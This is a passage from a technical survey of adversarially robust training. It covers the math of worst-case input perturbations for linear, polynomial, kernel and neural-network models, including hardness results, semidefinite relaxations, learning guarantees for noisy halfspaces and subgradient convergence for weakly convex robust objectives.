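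In a simulation with 10 inputs, 1,000 examples and an l2 radius of 3, the loss kept fluctuating under the exact attack but fell smoothly with $\xi=0.05$. The zero-weight threshold for these data is about 1.2, so the best weights at radius 3 are zero. The minimum therefore lies exactly on the kink at the origin, which is the case where smoothing should help most.

Convexity under the smoothed attack depends on averaging over many examples. In the one-weight example with one data point and $\xi=0.05$, the smoothed loss is 0.0065 at $w=0.98$ and 0.0213 at $w=0.94$. At the midpoint, $w=0.96$, it is 0.0145, which is above the average of those two values, 0.0139, so the loss is not convex. Near $w=1$, where the error is zero, the attack almost disappears and the loss is far below the true robust loss of 0.01.

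### How the algorithm's geometry selects the solution

When many directions drive the robust loss to 0, the algorithm determines which one the model ends up with. Gradient descent is one case of steepest descent, which moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest per unit of some norm. With the l2 norm, that direction is the negative gradient. With the l1 norm, each step changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry in absolute value, which gives coordinate descent. With the l-infinity norm, each step changes every weight by the same amount, which gives sign descent.

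Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, analyse this for linear models in continuous time, the limit of very small steps. Each method selects the direction with the largest robust margin per unit of its own norm. For example, take one training input $(2,1)$ with label $+1$ and an l-infinity radius of 0.5 in training:

| Method | Direction of the weights | Largest l-infinity change it withstands |
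|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Gradient descent | (3, 1) | 1.75 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 1.5 |

All three methods reach a robust loss of 0 at the training radius, but they differ in how far they stay robust beyond it. Coordinate descent does best because its norm, l1, is the one the attack penalises. The penalty is the same for all weight vectors of l1 length 1, so the attack doesn't change which of them has the largest margin. For the same reason, an l2 attack leaves the direction of gradient descent unchanged.

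### Exact dynamics in high dimension

The results on separable data describe the end of training or give only bounds on its progress. For l2 attacks on random data, *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* describes the whole run exactly in the limit of large input dimension $d$. The simplest case takes only a short calculation. Let the inputs have independent standard normal entries, and let the targets be $y=w^*\cdot x$ with $\|w^*\|_2=1$ and no noise. Stochastic gradient descent uses one new example per step, with half the squared error as its loss and a step size of $\kappa/d$.

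As $d$ grows, the randomness of single steps averages out, and two numbers describe the run, $M=w\cdot w^*$ and $N=\|w\|_2$. Let $s=\|w-w^*\|_2=\sqrt{1-2M+N^2}$, the typical size of an ordinary error, and $c=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. The earlier formula for Gaussian data gives an expected worst squared error of $L=s^2+2c\,\varepsilon Ns+\varepsilon^2N^2$.

If one unit of time $\tau$ is $d$ steps, then

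$$\frac{dM}{d\tau}=\kappa\Big[(1-M)\Big(1+\frac{c\,\varepsilon N}{s}\Big)-\frac{\varepsilon M}{N}(cs+\varepsilon N)\Big],$$

$$\frac{dN^2}{d\tau}=2\kappa\Big[(M-N^2)\Big(1+\frac{c\,\varepsilon N}{s}\Big)-\varepsilon N(cs+\varepsilon N)\Big]+\kappa^2L.$$

The last term comes from the noise of using one example at a time and is proportional to the robust loss. Without an attack, the loss and the noise both fall to 0 as the model fits the data, and the weights converge exactly to $w^*$ for any $\kappa<2$.

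With an attack, $w^*$ still minimises the expected robust loss for every radius up to $c$, but its loss is $\varepsilon^2$ and not 0. The noise therefore never disappears. For small $\kappa$ the weights stay at a distance of about

$$\frac{\kappa\,c\,\varepsilon}{2(c^2-\varepsilon^2)}$$

from $w^*$, and the loss stays at about $\varepsilon^2(1+\kappa)$. With $\varepsilon=0.3$ and $\kappa=0.1$, the distance is 0.022 and the loss 0.0995, against a minimum of 0.09. The distance grows quickly as the radius nears $c$, where $w^*$ stops being the best solution. Beyond a radius of $1/c\approx1.25$, the best weights are zero.

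The attack doesn't lower the largest stable step size in this setting. When the weights are very large, both the pull towards smaller weights and the noise are proportional to $L$. The equation for the length becomes $dN^2/d\tau\approx(\kappa^2-2\kappa)L$, so the weights shrink whenever $\kappa<2$, the same condition as in ordinary training.

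## When is a convex robust objective still hard to compute?

The worst case of a linear model has a formula because the score is linear in the input as well as in the weights. A model that multiplies inputs together can stay linear in its weights, so that its robust loss is still convex, but the formula is gone. The simplest example is a degree-2 polynomial classifier, which predicts the sign of

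$$p(x)=x^\top A x+b\cdot x+c.$$

The weights are the symmetric matrix $A$, the vector $b$ and the number $c$. For MNIST images there are 308,505 of them.

An example $x$ with label $y$ has robust margin at least $m$ if $y\,p(x+\delta)\ge m$ for every allowed $\delta$. For a single fixed $\delta$, this is a linear inequality in $A$, $b$ and $c$. The weights that satisfy all of these inequalities therefore form a convex set. There are infinitely many inequalities, however, and checking whether given weights satisfy them means minimising

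$$y\,p(x+\delta)=y\,\delta^\top A\,\delta+y\,(2Ax+b)\cdot\delta+y\,p(x)$$

over the perturbation set. If this quadratic curves upwards in every direction, the minimisation is convex and easy. But $y$ changes sign between the classes, so the quadratic can't curve upwards for both labels unless $A=0$, which makes the classifier linear again. In general the difficulty depends on the perturbation set.

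Suppose the classifier is $p(x)=c+x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3$ and the example is $x=0$ with label $+1$. The adversary wants all three products to be negative, but this is impossible because two of any three nonzero inputs have the same sign.

| Attack norm | A worst change | Robust margin |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | $(\varepsilon/2,\,-\varepsilon/2,\,0)$ | $c-\varepsilon^2/4$ |
| l2 | Any change of length $\varepsilon$ whose entries sum to 0 | $c-\varepsilon^2/2$ |
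| l-infinity | $(\varepsilon,\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon)$ | $c-\varepsilon^2$ |

With three inputs a short calculation settles each row. With hundreds, only the l2 row remains easy.

### The l2 ball and the S-lemma

Minimising a quadratic over an l2 ball, known as the trust-region problem, is tractable even when the quadratic curves downwards in some directions. The reason is the S-lemma, which Vladimir Yakubovich proved in 1971. Let $q$ and $g$ be quadratic functions of $\delta$, with $g$ positive somewhere. Then $q(\delta)\ge0$ wherever $g(\delta)\ge0$ if and only if some number $\tau\ge0$ satisfies $q(\delta)\ge\tau\,g(\delta)$ for every $\delta$.

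Here $q(\delta)=y\,p(x+\delta)-m$ and $g(\delta)=\varepsilon^2-\|\delta\|_2^2$. The multiplier $\tau$ works like a price: the adversary may leave the ball but pays $\tau$ for each unit of squared length beyond $\varepsilon^2$. At the right price, leaving doesn't help. What remains is to check that one quadratic function is nonnegative everywhere, which holds exactly when its matrix of coefficients has no negative eigenvalue. (Such a matrix is called positive semidefinite, written $\succeq0$.) The robust margin is therefore at least $m$ if and only if, for some $\tau\ge0$,

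$$\begin{pmatrix} yA+\tau I & \tfrac y2(2Ax+b)\\[2pt] \tfrac y2(2Ax+b)^\top & y\,p(x)-m-\tau\varepsilon^2\end{pmatrix}\succeq0.$$

In the three-input example, the upper-left block has eigenvalues $\tau+1$, $\tau-\tfrac12$ and $\tau-\tfrac12$, so $\tau$ must be at least $\tfrac12$. The corner entry then allows any $m$ up to $c-\varepsilon^2/2$, as in the table.

Every entry of the matrix is linear in $A$, $b$, $c$, $\tau$ and $m$, because $x$ and $y$ are fixed data. Training with the robust hinge loss is therefore a semidefinite program that minimises the average of the losses $\xi_i\ge0$, subject to the matrix condition for each example with $m=1-\xi_i$ and its own multiplier $\tau_i\ge0$. The program is exact and tractable, but large. For MNIST, each training image adds a 785-by-785 matrix constraint.

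The S-lemma is specific to quadratic polynomials. A cubic classifier is also linear in its weights, but Yurii Nesterov showed that maximising a cubic polynomial over an l2 ball is already NP-hard in general.

### The l-infinity box and the maximum cut

For an l-infinity attack, degree 2 is enough to make the inner problem NP-hard. Take any network of points joined by edges, give each point an input, and let

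$$p(x)=c+\sum_{\text{edges }(i,j)}x_i\,x_j.$$

At $x=0$ with label $+1$, the worst change lies at a corner of the box, because $p$ is linear in each input separately. Each corner assigns $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ to every point, which splits the points into two groups. An edge contributes $-\varepsilon^2$ if it runs between the groups and $+\varepsilon^2$ if it lies within one. If at most $K$ of the $E$ edges can run between the two groups, the robust margin is $c-\varepsilon^2(2K-E)$. Finding $K$ is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard, so computing the robust margin is also NP-hard.

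The l1 ball is no easier for these classifiers, though it was the easiest of the three for linear softmax models. By a theorem of Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus, when the sum has a minus sign in front of it, the l1 robust margin depends on the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another. Finding that size is also NP-hard.

Computer scientists use the name Quadratic Programming for the general problem of maximising $\sum_{i<j}a_{ij}x_ix_j$ over inputs equal to $\pm1$. This problem is unlike the convex quadratic programs used to train robust linear regression. The best known polynomial-time algorithm for it guarantees only a fraction of order $1/\log d$ of the maximum.

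A tractable bound follows from charging a separate price for each coordinate. If some $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_d\ge0$ make

$$y\,p(x+\delta)-m-\sum_j\tau_j\big(\varepsilon^2-\delta_j^2\big)$$

nonnegative for every $\delta$, the robust margin is at least $m$, because each term of the sum is nonnegative inside the box. The condition is again a matrix inequality that is linear in the weights. It is sufficient but no longer necessary. In the three-input example the best prices are all $\tfrac12$, and they certify a margin of $c-1.5\varepsilon^2$, although the true margin is $c-\varepsilon^2$.

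The dual of this bound shows where the gap comes from. It replaces each $\delta_i$ by a vector $u_i$ of length at most $\varepsilon$, and each product $\delta_i\delta_j$ by the inner product $u_i\cdot u_j$. Three vectors of length $\varepsilon$ in a plane can point 120 degrees apart, so that every pair has inner product $-\varepsilon^2/2$, but the pairwise products of three real numbers cannot all be negative.

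### Paying in radius

Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, look for a change within a larger box of radius $\gamma\varepsilon$ that does at least as much damage as the best one in the original box of radius $\varepsilon$. Approximation algorithms normally stay inside the allowed set and accept a worse objective value. Relaxing the radius instead suits robustness, because the algorithm either finds an adversarial example within radius $\gamma\varepsilon$ or proves that none exists within $\varepsilon$.

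Their algorithm for degree 2 solves the vector problem and then draws a random normal vector $\zeta$. If the polynomial has no linear terms, it sets $\hat\delta_i=u_i\cdot\zeta$. If there are linear terms, it also uses a unit reference vector $u_0$, keeps the part of $u_i$ along $u_0$ fixed, and randomizes only the rest. The average of $\hat\delta_i\hat\delta_j$ is $u_i\cdot u_j$, so the average damage equals the optimum of the vector problem, which is at least the true worst case. A single draw reaches this average with a probability bounded away from zero, so a few repetitions suffice.

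The random change leaves the box, but not by much. Each coordinate is normal with standard deviation at most $\varepsilon$, and the largest of $d$ such values is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log d}$. For 784 pixels, the largest is typically between three and four standard deviations. In the three-input example, a box $\sqrt{1.5}\approx1.22$ times as wide allows as much damage as the vector solution.

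Awasthi and colleagues use this to prove a learning guarantee. If some degree-2 polynomial classifies all data correctly under every l-infinity change of size $\varepsilon$, then a polynomial-time algorithm finds, from polynomially many examples, a degree-2 classifier with robust error as small as desired at radius $\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $\gamma=O(\sqrt{\log d})$. For linear classifiers the inner step is exact, so $\gamma=1$ and the guarantee holds at the full radius $\varepsilon$.

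The guarantee follows from the dual variables for the coordinates. If a polynomial is robust at radius $\varepsilon$, no random change drawn for radius $\varepsilon/\gamma$ can make it misclassify a training example, so the vector bound at that smaller radius must be positive. Some polynomial therefore satisfies the matrix conditions on every training example, and a semidefinite program can search for one directly. Awasthi and colleagues instead use the random changes as a test inside a general convex method.

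### Hardness of learning, as opposed to checking

Even if checking one classifier is hard, learning may not be, because the learner may choose a classifier that is easy to check. For example, with a single training point, a constant classifier is perfectly robust. Awasthi and colleagues show that learning can also be hard by building datasets that take away this choice.

The hardness proof starts from a matrix $A$ and a number $s$ for which it is hard to tell whether $x^\top Ax$ stays below $s$ on all $\pm1$ vectors or exceeds $\kappa s$ on some of them. It adds one extra input $z$ and considers the classifier $x^\top Ax-z$ at radius $\varepsilon=1/s$. On the order of $d^2$ labelled points force any degree-2 polynomial that classifies them all correctly to be close to this one. One of the points is $x=0$, $z=2\varepsilon$. Within radius $\varepsilon$ of this point, $z$ is at least $\varepsilon$,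 and the largest value of $x^\top Ax$ is below $\varepsilon$ in the first case and above $\kappa\varepsilon$ in the second. So a robust classifier exists in the first case. In the second, the radius must shrink by a factor of roughly $\sqrt\kappa$ before one exists, because shrinking the radius by a factor $t$ shrinks the quadratic by $t^2$.

If NP ≠ RP, meaning that randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems, every efficient learner must therefore lose a factor of order $\sqrt\kappa$ in the radius. Under the stronger assumption that no algorithm solves all NP problems in quasipolynomial time, meaning $e^{(\log n)^k}$ for some fixed $k$, $\kappa$ grows like a power of $\log d$. The upper and lower limits on this factor are then both powers of $\log d$. Accepting errors doesn't help much if the learner has to keep the full radius, because finding a polynomial with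 robust error below any fixed level under 1/4 is hard even when a perfectly robust one exists.

The vector relaxation also works as an attack on small neural networks. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output $\max(0,t)$, is a sum of linear terms and absolute values, and an absolute value $|t|$ is the maximum of $st$ over $-1\le s\le1$. The inner problem then includes products $s_i\delta_j$, which the same method can relax. On MNIST, Awasthi and colleagues attacked a network with 1,024 hidden units, trained adversarially at l-infinity radius 0.3. The relaxation found adversarial examples for 244 of 800 randomly chosen images on which PGD had failed, and for 297 of 300 images that PGD could break. Solving one relaxation took about 200 seconds on a desktop computer, so training with it would be very slow. The learning guarantee also doesn't carry over, because the network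 is not linear in its first-layer weights and the robust weights need not form a convex set.

### Why an oracle is enough for halfspaces

Awasthi and colleagues use the ellipsoid method, a general method for convex optimization. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains a solution, if one exists, and passes the centre to a separation oracle. This routine either confirms that the centre is a solution or returns a linear inequality that the centre violates and every solution satisfies. The method then discards the part of the ellipsoid that violates the inequality and encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. The number of rounds is polynomial, and the method doesn't need a list of all the constraints.

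For a halfspace, which predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$, the constraints are $y\,w\cdot z\ge1$ for every input $z$ that the adversary can reach from $x$. To test $w$, the routine minimises $y\,w\cdot z$ over these inputs. If the minimum is below 1, the minimising $z$ is an attack on $w$, and its constraint rules out $w$. Efficient training therefore needs only efficient minimisation of linear functions over the reachable set.

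The perturbation set can be a box with a different limit for each pixel, the intersection of an l2 ball and an l-infinity box, or a list of specific transformed images. It need not be convex, because a linear function has the same minimum on a set as on its convex hull. Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver showed that a separation oracle for a convex set, a routine that separates points from it, is enough to minimise linear functions over the set to any accuracy. A separation oracle for the perturbation set therefore yields one for the set of robust classifiers.

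Omar Montasser and colleagues proved the result for halfspaces in 2020 and showed that the condition is also necessary, in a suitable sense. Montasser's *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) covers efficient learning both when some halfspace is perfectly robust and when each label flips at random with a fixed probability.

A degree-2 polynomial classifier is a halfspace acting on $h(x)$, which lists all the inputs and their products. The adversary can reach the points $h(x+\delta)$, which form a curved surface, and minimising a linear function over this surface is the quadratic problem again. The S-lemma provides the oracle when $\delta$ ranges over an l2 ball, but for an l-infinity box, a polynomial-time oracle would let us solve the maximum-cut problem in polynomial time.

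### Kernels and random features

In a kernel model, the curved surface can lie in an infinite-dimensional space. A kernel $k(x,x')$ measures the similarity of two inputs and equals the inner product of their feature vectors, $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$, which may have infinitely many entries. With the Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|_2^2}$, the model is a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training input. This sum can have many peaks and valleys as $\delta$ varies, so a gradient attack can stop before reaching the worst input.

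Models with a frozen first layer have the same problem. For a network of points and edges, the function $\sum|x_i-x_j|$, summed over the edges, is a single layer of ReLU units with fixed weights, since $|t|=\max(0,t)+\max(0,-t)$. It is convex, so its largest value over the l-infinity box lies at a corner. Each corner splits the points into two groups by sign, and the function there equals $2\varepsilon$ times the number of edges between the groups, so maximising it again solves the maximum-cut problem. This first layer is built for the purpose, so the argument doesn't show that a layer with random weights is typically hard to attack, but no closed form is available for one either.

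Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, avoid the surface by letting the adversary add any vector of length at most $\varepsilon$ to $\phi(x)$. The model is linear in the features, and the perturbation set is now a ball, so the dual-norm argument for regression applies unchanged:

$$\max_{\|v\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y-f\cdot(\phi(x)+v)\big)^2=\big(|y-f(x)|+\varepsilon\|f\|\big)^2.$$

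Here $\|f\|$ is the length of the weight vector in feature space, which a computer can calculate from the kernel alone.

The new problem bounds the old one from above, provided that the feature ball covers the inputs the adversary can reach. For the Gaussian kernel, a change $\delta$ moves the features by a distance of

$$\sqrt{2-2e^{-\gamma\|\delta\|_2^2}},$$

so a feature radius of $\varepsilon$ covers all l2 changes of length up to $\sqrt{\tfrac1\gamma\ln\tfrac{2}{2-\varepsilon^2}}$. Ribeiro and colleagues list this length with $\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon^2$, which is too generous for radii below 1. With $\gamma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the protected length is 0.07, not 0.23. The feature radius can't be large either. Every $\phi(x)$ has length 1 under this kernel, so by the zero-weight formula for regression, the best model at any feature radius of 1 or more predicts 0 everywhere.

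The solver repeats ridge regression as it does for linear models, but uses kernel ridge regression in each round. Each round takes on the order of $n^3$ operations for $n$ examples, and a few rounds are usually enough. As in the linear case, a default radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ can be set without knowing the noise level. On several regression datasets, this default matched or outperformed kernel ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty.

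Ribeiro and colleagues also tested robustness on the Abalone data, where the model predicts a shellfish's age from its measurements. The scores are $R^2$, the share of variance that the model explains. $R^2$ is negative when the model does worse than always predicting the average.

| Training method | No attack | l2 attack, radius 0.1 | l-infinity attack, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
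| Feature changes, default radius | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature changes, radius 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature changes, radius 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input changes, l2 | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input changes, l-infinity | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Training on feature changes beat training on input changes, even under the input attacks that input-space training was meant to resist. This is probably because the feature-space objective is easier to optimise, as Ribeiro and colleagues also suggest. It can't be because that objective is closer to the goal, since it is only a bound on the input-space one. Their input-space baseline ran a gradient method for 300 passes over the data and ended up hardly more robust than ridge regression. Its training radius may also have been too small, as they give it as 0.05 in one place and 0.1 in another. The experiment therefore shows that a well-solved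 bound can beat a poorly solved exact problem, but not how the bound compares with the exact problem when that is solved well.

### Wrong labels and the 0-1 loss

For linear classifiers the inner problem is easy, but minimizing the robust error can still be hard. The robust error is the share of examples that the adversary can get misclassified, and reducing it is usually the real aim. For a halfspace, it is the share whose robust margin is not positive. If some halfspace has robust error zero, a linear program or the Perceptron finds one. If every halfspace makes some errors, perhaps because some labels are wrong, finding the halfspace with the fewest is NP-hard. The 0-1 loss is not convex, and the problem is hard even without an adversary.

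Suppose every input has norm at most 1 in the attack norm, and let OPT be the lowest robust error of any halfspace at radius $\varepsilon$. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019) gives an algorithm for l2 attacks that returns a halfspace whose robust error at radius $0.99\varepsilon$ is at most 1.01 OPT plus an arbitrarily small term. A good weight vector must have a substantial part within the few directions in which the inputs vary most, so the algorithm tries many candidates for that part, then repeats the step on the examples it still gets wrong.

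Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, replace this with a simpler method that works for every lp norm with $p\ge2$. It uses an online learner, such as a version of the Perceptron, which makes at most $M$ mistakes on any sequence of examples that some halfspace classifies robustly:

1. Start with an empty list of examples and train the online learner on the list.
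2. Collect the training examples that the resulting halfspace does not classify robustly at the slightly smaller radius. If there are none, stop. Otherwise stop with probability one half.
3. Pick one of the collected examples at random, add it to the list and return to step 1, up to $M+1$ times.

As long as the current halfspace makes noticeably more errors than the best one, the best halfspace gets some of the collected examples right, and a random pick has a fair chance of being one of them. If every pick is one of these examples, the list is consistent with a robust halfspace, and the learner makes at most $M$ mistakes. The probability that every pick succeeds is exponentially small in $M$, so the algorithm restarts exponentially many times and keeps the best result.

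The running time therefore depends on the mistake bound. With a small constant loss in both radius and error, it is as follows, apart from factors polynomial in the number of inputs and the desired accuracy:

| Attack norm | Mistake bound $M$ | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| l2 | $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ | $2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| lp, for fixed $p$ above 2 | $O(p/\varepsilon^2)$ | $2^{O(p/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
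| l-infinity | $O(\log d/\varepsilon^2)$ | $d^{\,O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |

The last column is about 2,000 for l2 and $10^{32}$ for l-infinity at radius 0.3 with 784 inputs, if the constants in the exponents are set to 1. These guarantees hold for any data, including data an opponent designed to be difficult.

### What a convex loss gives up

In practice one minimises a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, in place of the 0-1 loss. For linear models the resulting robust objective is tractable at any radius, but its minimiser may be a bad classifier. For example, suppose 99 examples have $x=0.005$ and label $+1$, one has $x=1$ and the wrong label, $-1$, and the radius is 0.002. Any positive weight classifies every example except the mislabelled one correctly under attack, so the best robust error is 1%. But the robust logistic loss is minimised at a negative weight, which has a robust error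 of 99%. This happens because the mislabelled input is 200 times as large as the others, and the logistic loss grows roughly in proportion to the size of an error.

Zou, Frei and Gu (2021), in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, prove that such failures are limited when the data behave well. In one of their settings, every input lies at least $\gamma_0$ from the boundary of the best halfspace, whether or not it is classified correctly. Adversarial training with the logistic loss at a radius of $(1-\nu)\gamma_0$ then achieves a robust error of order $\text{OPT}/(\nu\gamma_0)$, up to logarithmic factors. In the example, $\gamma_0$ is 0.005 and $\nu$ is 0.6, so the bound exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee, which is consistent with the failure there.

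Their other setting covers data spread smoothly around the origin, such as Gaussian data. The guaranteed robust error is of order $\sqrt{\text{OPT}}$ for l2 attacks and

$$d^{1/4}\sqrt{\text{OPT}}+d^{1/2}\,\text{OPT}$$

for l-infinity attacks. If OPT is 1% and the constants are 1, this gives 10% for l2, but 81% for l-infinity with 784 inputs. The setting also limits the radius. A share of the data proportional to $\varepsilon$ lies within reach of any boundary, so OPT can't be small unless the radius is.

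Zou and colleagues get better guarantees by making the outer problem nonconvex. They use a sigmoidal loss, which levels off at 2 for badly misclassified examples, and rescale the weights to dual norm 1 after each step. If the radius is small enough and the best classifier's ordinary error meets an extra condition, the robust error is within a constant factor of OPT for l2 attacks and within a factor of order $d^{1/4}$ for l-infinity attacks. The proof shows that each step tends to turn the weights towards the best halfspace. In the example with 100 points, their loss totals about 24 for the correct sign of the weight and about 195 for the other, so minimizing it selects the right classifier.

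### Lower bounds after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

For noisy halfspaces, the gap between the l2 and l-infinity running times once looked unavoidable. In 2019, Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that the time for l2 attacks must grow almost like $2^{1/\varepsilon^2}$. In 2020, they proved that for l-infinity attacks, the exponent of $d$ must be at least of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ for any algorithm that outputs a halfspace, comes within a factor of 1.5 of OPT, and gives up only a small fraction of the radius.

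Both proofs assume that 3-SAT is very hard to solve. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. The 2019 proof assumes a randomised form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT takes time exponential in $n$. The 2020 proof assumes Gap-ETH, under which it takes exponential time even to distinguish lists that some assignment satisfies from lists in which every assignment violates a fixed fraction of the conditions.

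According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI published a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT on 26 October 2026. Its AI had found the algorithm, and the Lean proof checker verified the proof. Anthropic also published a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. An algorithm that solves 3-SAT exactly also solves the gap version, so Gap-ETH is false too, and both lower bounds are now unsupported.

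The l2 bound may be easy to repair. Aaronson (2026) puts the new algorithm's running time at roughly $e^{n/\sqrt{\log n}}$. This is still more than $2^{n^{0.999}}$ for large $n$, and the 2019 argument seems to need only that formulas of length $n$ take about that long. The l-infinity bound is more sensitive to the speedup. It was meant to separate $2^{(\log d)/\varepsilon^2}$ from $2^{1/\varepsilon^2}$, whose exponents differ by a factor of $\log d$, and the new algorithm saves a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$ in the exponent.

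None of this produces a faster way to train a robust classifier, because the proofs convert a fast learning algorithm into a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, not the other way around. The learning algorithms are unaffected, as are the results that rest only on NP-hardness, including the hardness of computing the worst l-infinity change for a degree-2 classifier and of finding the best halfspace when labels are wrong. The hardness results for learning degree-2 classifiers also stand, because $e^{n/\sqrt{\log n}}$ is far more than polynomial or quasipolynomial time. But it is again an open question whether l-infinity attacks make noisy halfspaces harder to learn than l2 attacks do.

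## What does the robust objective look like for neural networks?

For neural networks, the robust objective still has kinks and is no longer convex, even for the two-weight network $f(x)=vwx$. Its slope has the same bound as the ordinary loss's slope, and if the activation functions are smooth, there is also a limit on how sharply it can curve downwards. That limit is enough to prove that subgradient methods make progress.

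### A limit on downward curvature

Suppose that for every allowed change $\delta$, the gradient of $\ell_\delta$, the loss at the changed input, differs by at most $L_w\|u-v\|_2$ between any two weight vectors $u$ and $v$. Then the robust loss $\phi$ is weakly convex with constant $L_w$, which means that $\phi(w)+\tfrac{L_w}{2}\|w\|_2^2$ is convex. The proof takes three lines:

1. For every $\delta$, $\big(\nabla\ell_\delta(u)-\nabla\ell_\delta(v)\big)\cdot(u-v)\ge-L_w\|u-v\|_2^2$.
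2. Adding $\tfrac{L_w}{2}\|w\|_2^2$ to $\ell_\delta$ adds $L_w\|u-v\|_2^2$ to the left-hand side, so the slope of the new function never falls along any line, and the function is convex.
3. The maximum of these convex functions over $\delta$ is $\phi(w)+\tfrac{L_w}{2}\|w\|_2^2$, which is therefore convex.

*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) states this fact for min-max problems in general. As with convexity, it doesn't matter how the loss varies with the input. The robust objective can still have kinks, but its slope can only jump upwards at them, as at the bottom of a V. It can't have a peak like an upside-down V, because adding any multiple of $\|w\|_2^2$ would not make that peak convex.

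Davis and Grimmer (2017), in *Proximally Guided Stochastic Subgradient Method for Nonsmooth, Nonconvex Problems*, list an equivalent condition that the function's value at the midpoint of $u$ and $v$ exceeds the average of its values at $u$ and $v$ by at most $\tfrac{L_w}{8}\|u-v\|_2^2$. In the two-weight network with radius 0.1, the robust loss is 0.01 at both $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and 1 at their midpoint. The squared distance between the two points is 8, so $L_w$ must be at least 0.99. From the second derivatives, $L_w = 4.62$ is enough for all weights within $\sqrt2$ of the origin.

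No single constant works for all weights. At $v=w=s$, the curvature in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other becomes negative without bound as $s$ grows. Larger networks have the same problem, since one layer's weights multiply another's. Wang and colleagues treat the Lipschitz assumption as valid for networks with smooth activations such as the sigmoid, but strictly it also requires the weights to stay in a bounded region.

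### Measuring progress near a kink

Since the objective $F$ isn't convex, there is no general guarantee that the loss approaches its minimum. The usual substitute is to show that the gradient shrinks to zero, but this fails at kinks. Davis and Grimmer give the example of $|w|$, whose slope is 1 or $-1$ however close $w$ is to the minimum at 0.

The Moreau envelope gets round this by smoothing the objective:

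$$F_\lambda(w)=\min_v\Big\{F(v)+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\|v-w\|_2^2\Big\},\qquad \lambda<\frac1{L_w}.$$

Let $\hat w$ be the minimising $v$, called the proximal point. The envelope has the gradient $(w-\hat w)/\lambda$ everywhere. The objective $F$ is no higher at $\hat w$ than at $w$, and it has a subgradient at $\hat w$ that is no larger in norm than the envelope's gradient. So if the envelope's gradient is small, $w$ is close to $\hat w$, which is an almost stationary point of $F$.

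In the one-weight example with radius 0.1, the slope of the robust loss at $w=1.018$ is 0.26. With $\lambda=0.5$, the proximal point is exactly 1, so the envelope's gradient is only $0.018/0.5=0.036$. As the weight approaches 1 from above, the envelope's gradient tends to 0, while the slope of the robust loss tends to 0.22.

Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges at the rate $O(k^{-1/4})$ on weakly convex functions*, prove that the plain method drives this gradient to zero. For a weakly convex function, a subgradient $g$ at $w$ satisfies

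$$F(v)\ge F(w)+g\cdot(v-w)-\frac{L_w}{2}\|v-w\|_2^2\quad\text{for all }v.$$

The gradient of the loss at an exactly worst input satisfies this, because the robust loss is at least the loss at that input for every $v$ and equals it at $w$. Putting $v=\hat w$ shows that a short enough step moves the weights closer to $\hat w$, which lowers the envelope. With $\lambda=1/(2L_w)$, step size $\alpha$ and subgradients of length at most $G$, each step gives

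$$F_\lambda(w_{t+1})\le F_\lambda(w_t)-\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\nabla F_\lambda(w_t)\|_2^2+\alpha^2L_wG^2.$$

If training uses random batches, this holds on average. Let $R$ be the initial envelope value minus the minimum of $F$. If we sum over $T$ steps and choose the best constant step size, the average squared length of the envelope's gradient is at most $4G\sqrt{L_wR/T}$. Reaching a gradient of length $s$ therefore takes up to $16\,G^2L_wR/s^4$ steps. If $G=L_w=R=1$, that is 160,000 steps for $s=0.1$ and 2.56 million for $s=0.05$.

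Davis and Grimmer had earlier reached the same rate with a method that repeatedly solves a strongly convex subproblem. The later proof shows that ordinary subgradient steps reach it without solving these subproblems. Both results guarantee only stationarity, and a stationary point can have a high loss.

### Approximate attacks and ReLU units

The guarantee assumes that the attack finds the exact worst input. If the attack only finds a loss within $e$ of the maximum, the right side of the subgradient inequality drops by an extra $e$, and the bound on the average squared gradient gains a term $4L_we$ that more training cannot remove. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* proves the guarantee for this case. With $L_w=1$ and $e=0.01$, the bound on the gradient's length levels off at 0.2. For a neural network, nobody knows $e$, because PGD can stop at a local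 maximum far below the global one.

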